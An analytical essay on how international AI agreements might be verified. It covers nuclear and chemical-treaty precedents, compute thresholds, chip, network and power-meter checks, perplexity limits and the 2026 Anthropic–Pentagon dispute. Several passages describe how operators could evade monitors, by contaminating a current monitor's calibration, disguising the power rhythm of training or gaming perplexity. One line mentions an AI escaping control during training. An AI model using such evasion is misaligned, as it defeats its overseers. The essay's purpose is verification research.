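The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries with civilian nuclear plants are not diverting material to bombs. Its basic method is to check the stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium that each plant's operator declares. Inspectors count containers, measure samples and examine seals and camera footage to find out whether any material has gone missing. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, so inspectors try to detect a loss of that size. The method works because the material is scarce, since nobody can make plutonium in quantity without a reactor.

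Even so, the accounting is never exact. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount of missing plutonium inspectors are trying to detect. This is one reason they also need the cameras and seals.

The START treaties between Washington and Moscow relied on objects that inspectors could count, mainly missiles, launchers and bombers. Each side exchanged data, opened its bases to visits and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Under the first treaty, inspectors also permanently monitored certain facilities and checked every vehicle and container big enough to hold a treaty-limited item. New START replaced this monitoring with periodic visits. Wasil and colleagues suggest this may have been because permanent monitoring was expensive and trust had grown.

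Chemical weapons are harder to track because many of their ingredients have ordinary industrial uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons therefore first has members declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, which its inspectors then visit. A member that suspects another of hiding something can also request a "challenge inspection" with as little as 12 hours' notice. The accused country cannot refuse it. No member requested one in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

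Inspectors have been better at checking what governments declare than at finding what they hide. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, and the IAEA later confirmed the violations. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which began in 1973, employed more than 50,000 people to develop and produce biological weapons. Western governments learned its size from scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add checks to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because a country could still have cheated at sites it did not have to declare, and partly to protect companies' secrets.

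Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Syria continued to use chemical weapons after joining the ban in 2013, and Russia shielded it with vetoes in the UN Security Council. Russia also halted New START inspections in August 2022 and later suspended its participation in the treaty. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but neither could send inspectors to check that the other was doing so. The treaty expired in February 2026.

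### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

Two drones in the same hangar can have the same airframe, camera, processor and warhead, even if one sends video to an operator who picks its targets and the other picks its own. The only difference may be a software setting. An inspector couldn't learn how the drones choose targets by counting them or visiting the base, even if the army had declared every aircraft there. Autonomy also requires no scarce ingredient, since an army can copy the software at almost no cost.

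An inspector could ask someone to cut the radio link in flight to see whether the drone continues its attack. The test would show only what the software did that day, and, as Lamberth and Scharre warn, a state could change the code once inspectors leave. A stricter treaty might make armies leave out the processor that recognises targets, which an inspector could confirm by opening the casing. But armies want onboard processors for other reasons, such as finding the way when an enemy jams satellite navigation. The definition diplomats agreed in Geneva depends on what a weapon can do, so it probably covers a drone whose autonomous mode is switched off, and an inspector would have to look for a mode that nobody is using.

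The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise too. Their chapter appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Warships have traditionally needed space for a crew, which helps observers recognise them. A cargo ship that steers itself could carry missile launchers and look like any other cargo ship.

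Vaynman and Volpe propose that governments deliberately make military AI look different from civilian AI. They point to long-range missiles and space rockets, which both superpowers deployed in similar ways in the 1960s. By the 1970s, armed forces had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while civilian agencies kept launching liquid-fuelled rockets above ground, so observers could tell the two apart. Governments could similarly require military AI to use separate chips, isolated networks, or a cryptographic mark in its software.

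One weakness of the missile example is that armed forces moved their missiles underground to protect them, whereas an army gains little from marking its drones. A mark can prove that a system is military, but an army that wanted to cheat would leave it off. By 2026, armed forces were also making their systems harder to distinguish from civilian ones by adopting the same commercial AI models as everyone else.

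### What a large training run gives away

Training a frontier model takes equipment that is difficult to hide. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governments can detect, measure and restrict access to large amounts of computing power. Data and algorithms are much harder to control this way.

Suppose a treaty made governments declare every training run of 10²⁶ operations or more, and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

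- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work for a single chip.
- 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so finishing in that time takes about 29,000 chips.
- At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they draw about 40 megawatts.

This is more electricity than 30,000 American homes use, so the local power company would certainly know about it. The result does not depend much on the exact power assumed per chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) assumes 1.1 kilowatts for a single board and its overhead, which would still give 32 megawatts.

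The chips are also hard to obtain. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023, and TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominated production. ASML, a Dutch company, supplies the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could therefore register each chip at the factory and track it until disposal, much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. Treaty inspectors have relied on equipment that is scarce and countable, and on sites they can visit, and a large training run has something of all three features.

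But finding the chips does not reveal what they are computing. The same 29,000 chips could be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or simulate the climate. The discovery of a data centre is therefore only a starting point for an AI inspector, unlike the discovery of undeclared plutonium, which is itself a violation.

### The checks proposed in 2025 and 2026

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) begins with declarations, as nuclear safeguards do. Each government would confidentially report its large data centres and what ran on them. Inspectors would then have to establish that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that no other large data centres exist. A government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat only the weakest of these checks. Baker and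 colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checking, so that the others still work if one fails.

**Security features inside the chips** could reveal the most. With "secure boot", a chip runs only approved system software, which could keep a signed log of the chip's work. With "Confidential Computing", a developer and an inspector both encrypt their data so that only a program they have examined in advance can use it, and the hardware signs the result. Companies including Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of this, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But the Nvidia version that Ansari reviewed did not work across many chips at once, which a frontier training run would require. Each government would also have to trust chips that the other's companies may have designed. Ansari thinks the hardware only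 needs to reveal tampering, as a broken IAEA seal does, not withstand every attack.

Inspectors could also read the performance counters that chips already contain. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests whether these counters can be used to classify the work on each machine, which could help catch a developer who splits a run among several cloud companies. Kimpson and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that one such method recognised training 98% of the time. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases when operators disguised the work.

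**Network taps** would copy the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler but still schematic design, which places a device on the link between a whole data centre and the outside world.

**Sensors outside the chips** have produced more experimental results. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and recorded about 23 hours of work. The monitor learned to recognize permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in nearly nine hours.

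However, an operator could make this monitor miss hidden training by contaminating the recordings used to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the half-hour of recordings, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and showed no sign of a fault. The experiment also used a single chip and a very small model, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work in a data centre with thousands of chips.

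To detect training at the level of a whole data centre, Kimpson and colleagues look for a regular rise and fall in its power use. About once a second, the chips in a training run finish a burst of calculation and pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. A meter that takes two readings a second can detect this pattern. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody tried to hide, with false alarms 1% of the time.

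An operator can blur the rhythm by varying how much work the chips do in each cycle. The best disguise escaped detection over a full day in 13% of simulated runs. But training a model this way took 93% to 267% more compute in small tests. At that rate, the 10²⁶ run would need between 56,000 and 106,000 chips instead of 29,000, so hiding it would require a larger data centre. The meter could also flag other work with a similar rhythm as training, and nobody had yet tried the detection method on a real data centre.

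Sensors would work best alongside proof-of-learning. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, and inspectors rerun a few stretches to see whether they get the same result. Power readings help show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity the chips used. The reruns would have to take place on a small computer cluster that both governments trust, and Baker and colleagues list building such a cluster among the unfinished tasks.

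**The three layers that depend on people** are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They need little new technology, and people exposed the secret programmes in Iran and the Soviet Union. But the Soviet programme, Biopreparat, had been running for sixteen years when its first scientist defected, which would be far too slow for AI. Companies are also using AI to do more of their research, so fewer employees may know about a secret project.

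Governments could use infrared satellites to find undeclared data centres by their heat. They could also make chips report their location by answering a coded challenge from a trusted server, which times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats locating chips as a separate goal from ruling out large training runs on them.

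Some checks could begin inside companies without a treaty. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log every job its chips run and publish how it divides its computing power. A company that agreed to slow down might cut research on new capabilities from 66% of its compute to 20%. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, and estimate that stricter auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. At a company with 500,000 chips, that error could hide 30,000 chips, enough for the whole 10²⁶ run. The 1% error in nuclear material accounting creates the same problem.

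Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes figures on how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

Visits to known data centres and tips from insiders could start sooner than the other checks. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also call for more research and testing. Their team includes Chinese, American and British researchers, among them Jeffrey Ding, who studied the sharing of nuclear locks. Both governments would be more likely to trust monitoring equipment if their own experts had helped design it.

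### A threshold that keeps falling

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that AI algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that continues, developers will soon need far fewer chips to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. The last column of the table shows what would happen to the IAEA's plutonium figure if it fell at the same rate.

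| Time | Operations needed | Chips for 100 days | Power | Plutonium equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | 8 kilograms |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 7 megawatts | 1.3 kilograms |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 1.1 megawatts | 220 grams |
| After three years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 | 190 kilowatts | 37 grams |

The real plutonium figure stays at 8 kilograms. A skilled designer might build a bomb with less, but the amount needed does not shrink every year, so nuclear inspectors have had decades to improve their methods. After two years, an AI inspector would be looking for about 100 servers that use no more power than an ordinary company's data centre. Baker and colleagues' proposals cover only the use of thousands of chips over several months.

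A cheat might even finish sooner by waiting. With 5,000 chips, a training run of 10²⁶ operations that starts today would take about 580 days. If the cheat first waits a year for better algorithms, training to the same capability would take about 97 days, for a total of roughly 460 days including the wait.

New monitoring hardware would take longer than that to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even at the low end, five and a half years, gains of sixfold a year would reduce the 29,000 chips to two. The trend can't be relied on for that long, but even much slower progress would make the threshold outdated by the time the new chips were widespread.

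Some leading models are already trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December that this was true of most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty with a 10²⁶ threshold would not have covered those models. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), quotes Kaplan as adding that many "used considerably less", and calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's most powerful models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

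Negotiators could choose a lower threshold, such as the 10²⁵ training operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need fewer than 10²⁵ in about 15 months, and a lower threshold would cover more harmless work. AI companies were also debating whether to base limits on how well a model predicts text instead of on compute.

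Developers have other ways to stay below a threshold. They can fine-tune an existing model, train a new one on a larger model's outputs, or use more compute for each answer after training. They can also spread training across distant sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way over ordinary internet connections. These are much smaller than frontier models, but the methods are improving quickly.

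Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a particular capability out of reach forever. They want inspectors to watch the largest training runs so that governments understand the newest capabilities and can prepare defences before others catch up. The same arithmetic shows how much time this might give governments. If inspectors can reliably find any site with at least 5,000 chips, a capability that first takes 29,000 chips would stay within their view for about a year. One that first takes 290,000 would do so for a little over two years, because ten times as many chips adds only about 15 months.

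That may be enough to fix vulnerable software or train hospital staff to recognise a new threat. This aim is much more modest than that of nuclear safeguards, which try to stop a country from ever building a bomb in secret.

### What inspectors would learn

These estimates assume that a rival learns the newest methods as soon as they exist. If a leading company keeps them secret, the number of chips a rival needs will fall more slowly. Secrecy therefore helps preserve the threshold, but it also makes inspections harder to accept.

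METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in the United States. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had at least seen the evidence and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic would worry about what a Chinese inspector saw as well as what was published.

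Vaynman and Volpe think this problem puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. If military and civilian systems look alike, an inspector has to examine the code to tell them apart, which may reveal a country's military weaknesses and commercial secrets. The IAEA had an easier task because inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's other weapons or the rest of its economy.

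Arms inspectors have sometimes been able to verify weapons without learning secret details about them. Under New START, crews covered a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their exact shape. For AI, Baker and colleagues suggest a sealed computer that both governments have examined. The developer would load its model, the inspector would load a test, and the computer would release only "pass" or "fail". This answers much of the dead-zone argument in principle, but a single undiscovered flaw in the computer could expose a model worth billions of dollars, so governments would probably want years of testing before using it on their best models.

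A power meter requires much less trust because it has no access to the model. But it can show only that training probably took place, not whether the resulting model is safe. Inspectors would have to combine it with methods that reveal more, or accept a rule that covers only the amount of training.

A list of data centres would be sensitive too, since an enemy could use it to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

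### Arms control and the non-proliferation alternative

According to its editors, most contributors to Kreps and colleagues' collection agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to advanced AI. Vaynman and Volpe reject an "IAEA for AI" because AI is so widely used in both armed forces and the economy. Their argument is strongest against rules on how armies use models, which inspectors could hardly check without seeing military software, and weaker against a rule that governments must declare large training runs. Miles Brundage, another contributor, helped write the six-layer proposal.

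Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of its models. The treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons while they pursued disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. For AI, Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement among the states that make the latest chips. These states could build location checks into the chips and design them to work only with approval, so that a smuggled chip would be of little use.

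A non-proliferation regime requires less of the leading powers than arms control does. The United States and China could keep their most capable models and cooperate to prevent their spread to terrorists or unstable governments. They could then add norms on how everyone uses AI, such as keeping people in charge of nuclear launches, without counting anything.

Whether this could work depends largely on the supply of chips. Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need rare materials or specialised factories. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built competitive models despite American export controls. Ansari regards chip manufacturing as such a choke point, though one that may not last, and cites Belfield's judgement that the controls have been mostly successful. The two views are easier to reconcile given that export controls can limit how many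 chips a country can buy, but better algorithms let it do more with those it has.

Governments can enforce the norm against using nuclear weapons without inspectors, because everyone would know if a country used one. An attack by an AI system is much harder to trace, so norms on the use of AI depend on good investigation after an incident. The planned US-China channel might eventually support such investigations.

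Vaynman and Volpe's own proposal resembles non-proliferation more than their criticism suggests. They want a "cartel" of leading states and companies to set standards for military AI and require others to follow them in exchange for technology, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does with nuclear exports. They doubt a deal between the United States and China alone would be enough. Michael Horowitz, one of the collection's editors, is more sceptical of the nuclear comparison, and in 2025 he and Lauren Kahn published "Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance".

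Non-proliferation seems the better fit for slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities, provided governments expect a delay of a year or two and not permanent control. It does much less about accidents, because it would leave alone the countries and companies building the most powerful models. Other members could not easily force them to be careful either, because the United States and China both have vetoes in the Security Council, where the IAEA sends its most serious cases.

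## AI companies that serve both civilian users and armed forces

A non-proliferation agreement would leave the leading AI developers, nearly all of them companies, largely to supervise themselves. Diplomats wrote military norms for governments that control their own forces. Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, each government owned the ships and could punish a captain who disobeyed. A government that makes a promise about advanced AI owns almost none of the models, so it has to persuade or compel companies to comply, and they can lobby against the promise or sue.

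Companies are more independent of the state in some countries than in others. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Chinese law compels domestic companies to cooperate with state security organs on request. Such a law makes open refusal unlikely, though it gives officials no information about whether a model is safe. In the United States, Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon in February 2026 and then challenged the government in two courts.

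### From bans on military use to defence contracts

Several leading AI developers once restricted military use of their technology. In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used image recognition to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees protested, and in 2018 Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses, and Meta's licence for its Llama models had a similar ban.

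None of these bans lasted. OpenAI deleted its general ban in January 2024 but kept a rule against using its services to develop weapons. Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies in November 2024, and Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic agreements worth up to $200 million each.

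A company's policy on military use is an unusually fragile "small n" norm, in Sweijs and Romansky's sense. Google abandoned its promise without needing anyone else's consent. Each developer that accepted military work increased the commercial pressure on the others to accept it, because the Pentagon could buy from a competitor.

Anthropic narrowed its restrictions. By January 2026 it allowed the Pentagon to use its model, Claude, for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

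### The dispute over Claude

The most detailed public record of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, during discussions about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

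Those restrictions existed only in the contract. The court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The company could therefore obtain a promise from its own government but could not verify that the promise was kept, which is the same problem rival governments have with each other.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Pentagon officials by email that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) added that, as far as the company knew, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

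On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would keep it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later observed that these threats were inconsistent, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

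Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that operational decisions belong to the military and that Anthropic's exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

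The Pentagon's reasons went beyond the contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes a memorandum by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. Michael pointed to Anthropic's ability to alter Claude's safeguards and weights. He also doubted that the software would keep working when the military needed it, because an executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

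Hegseth had used two different laws, so the case went to two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Designation under a defence procurement law | Designation under a 2018 supply chain law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, by two judges to one |
| Main reasoning | The government was punishing a critic and had no real basis for fearing sabotage | A supplier can create a risk by controlling how its product works, even with good intentions |

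In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's criticism in the press. The judge found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

The appeals court in Washington applied a broader legal definition of risk and held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shaped the behaviour of each new version of Claude through training, and an army could not use an old version forever, although Anthropic had no hidden switch to disable the model. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforced its terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would face the same threat.

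Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law.

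### Who decides how an army may use a civilian model

Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, and the Pentagon's AI portal already offered Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. One company's limits on military use therefore bind an army only while it wants that company's product. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two exceptions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, force a company to drop them or do without frontier models.

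Anthropic's exceptions were also an attempt by a civilian supplier to limit an army, the reverse of the transfer from military to civilian AI that supporters of military norms hope for. Its clause on autonomous warfare went further than anything governments had agreed in Geneva. Developers can offer knowledge that diplomats lack. Amodei, for example, based his argument on how Claude behaved in tests, including where it failed.

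The Pentagon has a serious case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that the military faces operational uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but they can't remove Amodei. Some people who want strict limits on autonomous weapons might still prefer elected officials to write them. But the officials were asking for permission to do anything the law allowed, and lawmakers had not yet addressed some of the uses in question.

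Nine months later, according to Treasury Secretary Bessent, Trump agreed with Xi that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. That commitment is looser than Anthropic's clause, but it suggests that the administration objected partly to a company imposing the limit and might accept a similar one in an agreement with a rival power. A White House promise is also more valuable to China than a clause in an American company's contract, which Chinese officials may never see and the Pentagon can escape by changing suppliers.

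### Government control over model releases

The American government has also gained more control over what companies release to the public. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable for 19 days. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

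The power to halt a release partly answers the objection that governments don't command the companies that build advanced AI. With that power, the United States could promise a rival that no American company will release a model above some danger threshold without testing it first. In 2023 it could hardly have made that promise credible.

A government that can block the release of AI models still has far less control over them than it has over its navy. Officials can stop a company from selling a model, but they can't use this power to make the model safe, and it has little effect on models that a company uses only internally. An AI could also escape its developer's control during training, before anyone applies to release it.

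Other countries would also find it hard to rely on this power. In 1972, American naval officers and their Soviet counterparts could read the rules they had to follow. The Information reported that, as of early November 2026, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. If the rules stay secret, a foreign government cannot tell whether officials delayed a model because it was dangerous or because of a quarrel with its maker. After the dispute over Claude, some people would suspect a quarrel. Published criteria would do more for international cooperation than additional powers, and would also give companies clearer grounds for appeal.

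### A private version of arms control

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree among themselves on limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability. The proposal resembles arms control more than earlier company promises did, because it would restrict the technology itself.

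Arms control needs something to count. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. Suppose a model reads a passage and gives the next three pieces of text, as they turn out to be, probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:

- Multiplied together, the probabilities are 1/64.
- The cube root of 1/64 is 1/4, the model's typical probability for each piece.
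- Perplexity is the inverse, 4. The model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options.

For a passage of N pieces, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to piece i. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which ranks models in the same order. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous collection of text.

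In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI methods draw on the intelligence that models gain during pretraining, so perplexity tracks progress better than tests of particular skills. He also published OpenAI's figures, though they would give competitors a clearer idea of the company's position. Twelve days later, Kaplan responded "in kind" with Anthropic's figures. No treaty required either disclosure, and the two companies acted faster than most governments would. Confidence-building measures are meant to encourage this kind of reciprocal step.

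Kaplan was less convinced that a limit should be based on perplexity, mainly because this leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a developer rewards a model for good results. That stage can have a large effect on capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If companies could not lower their models' perplexity, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the time to find better training methods.

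The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships but not the number of cruisers, so the major navies competed to build large cruisers instead. Governments extended the limits to cruisers in 1930. AI companies could likewise add a second measure, but they would first have to agree on how to count progress from reinforcement learning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models whose weights anyone can download and found that those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models did overall. If the same held for the leading companies, progress that now takes 12 months would take about 23 under a limit on perplexity alone, with an uncertainty range of 16 to 34 months. He doubts how well the result would carry over, particularly once companies had no other way to improve.

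Perplexity figures are also hard to compare between companies, as Pachocki acknowledged. Even honest companies could report different numbers for the same ability, because models can split text into pieces differently. If one model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16. If another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/4, it has predicted the whole word equally well, but its perplexity is 4. A common test scored per character would fix this.

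Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never produces the letter Z. It would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and the company could claim to be far from the limit. An auditor would notice this trick, but might miss subtler ones without reading the company's training code and data.

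Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, provided a reasonable third party decides whether companies are complying. They worry more about methods that companies discover but don't use while the limit applies. Capabilities could jump if a company broke the agreement or a thief stole those methods, so they would prefer to restrict research on better pretraining methods too. Dean and Larsen's plan to move computing power away from such research has a related problem, because a company could later move it back.

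A private agreement between AI companies lacks most of what made military agreements work. The Soviet and American navies could see each other's violations, but one AI company cannot observe another's training runs. Companies also could not easily punish a rival that cheated, except by breaking the agreement themselves. An agreement among rivals to hold back their products might even count as collusion under American competition law, although Pachocki's suggestion that each company adopt the limits individually may reduce that risk. He does not seem to think companies can manage alone. In *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, Mink describes a September essay in which Pachocki wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

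### Whether military use weakens civilian standards

Serving both armed forces and the public could also affect what companies mean by "safe". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) contrasts frontier AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the first atomic bombs, helped develop methods for deciding how much risk a society should accept. He recommended keeping the risk from nuclear power below about 100 deaths a year per million people, which gave engineers a number to test designs against. Starr thought engineers should measure the risks and leave democratic institutions to decide which to accept.

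Governments have not agreed on any such threshold for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have set their own, using a supposed race with China to justify rapid military adoption. In their view, the companies kept terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", but loosened their meaning. A safety case was traditionally a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, which makes one hard to write for a general-purpose model.

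Their main concern is that this will lower the standards for defence systems. That could in turn endanger civilians, because military engineering standards can set precedents for civilian ones. For example, suppose an army accepts a chatbot for planning ambulance routes after a few weeks of informal testing. The developer could then tell a small city's emergency service that the product is good enough for the armed forces, and if the city has no engineers of its own, it might take that as proof.

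The best reply is that the two fields influence each other, as Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge. An army that demanded a numerical limit on failures could give civilian regulators a standard they lack. Conn makes a similar argument for learning from military caution. The EU's AI Act would also still cover a European hospital's use of the model, regardless of what the Pentagon had accepted.

The dispute over Claude does not fully support either side. The developer thought its model too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and the pressure to remove the restriction on that use came from the military. But other developers agreed to work with the Pentagon, and Khlaaf and Myers West expect competition between suppliers to lower standards. The risk they identify is plausible, but they do not document a civilian standard that fell because of military use. By Starr's reasoning, neither Hegseth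 nor Amodei should have decided the question alone.

### How the chemical treaty bound companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention is one model for binding companies through their governments. It covers a technology that private firms control, and its rules apply to thousands of industrial plants. The treaty is between states, but each member must pass laws that apply it to everyone on its territory. Companies that break the rules answer to their own country's courts, and each government is accountable to the other members for compliance.

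Chemical companies helped design this system. During the negotiations in the 1980s, the American industry's trade association advised diplomats on which chemicals mattered and how to protect trade secrets. Companies in several countries let governments rehearse inspections at their plants. In 1989 industry representatives from around the world met government officials in Canberra and supported a ban on chemical weapons. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the trade association lobbied for it.

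Chemical companies had commercial reasons to support the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty restricted trade in certain chemicals with non-members, and the American chemical industry association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. Companies also wanted to distance themselves from poison gas after Western firms had supplied Iraq's chemical weapons programme. Biological arms control had no comparable support from industry.

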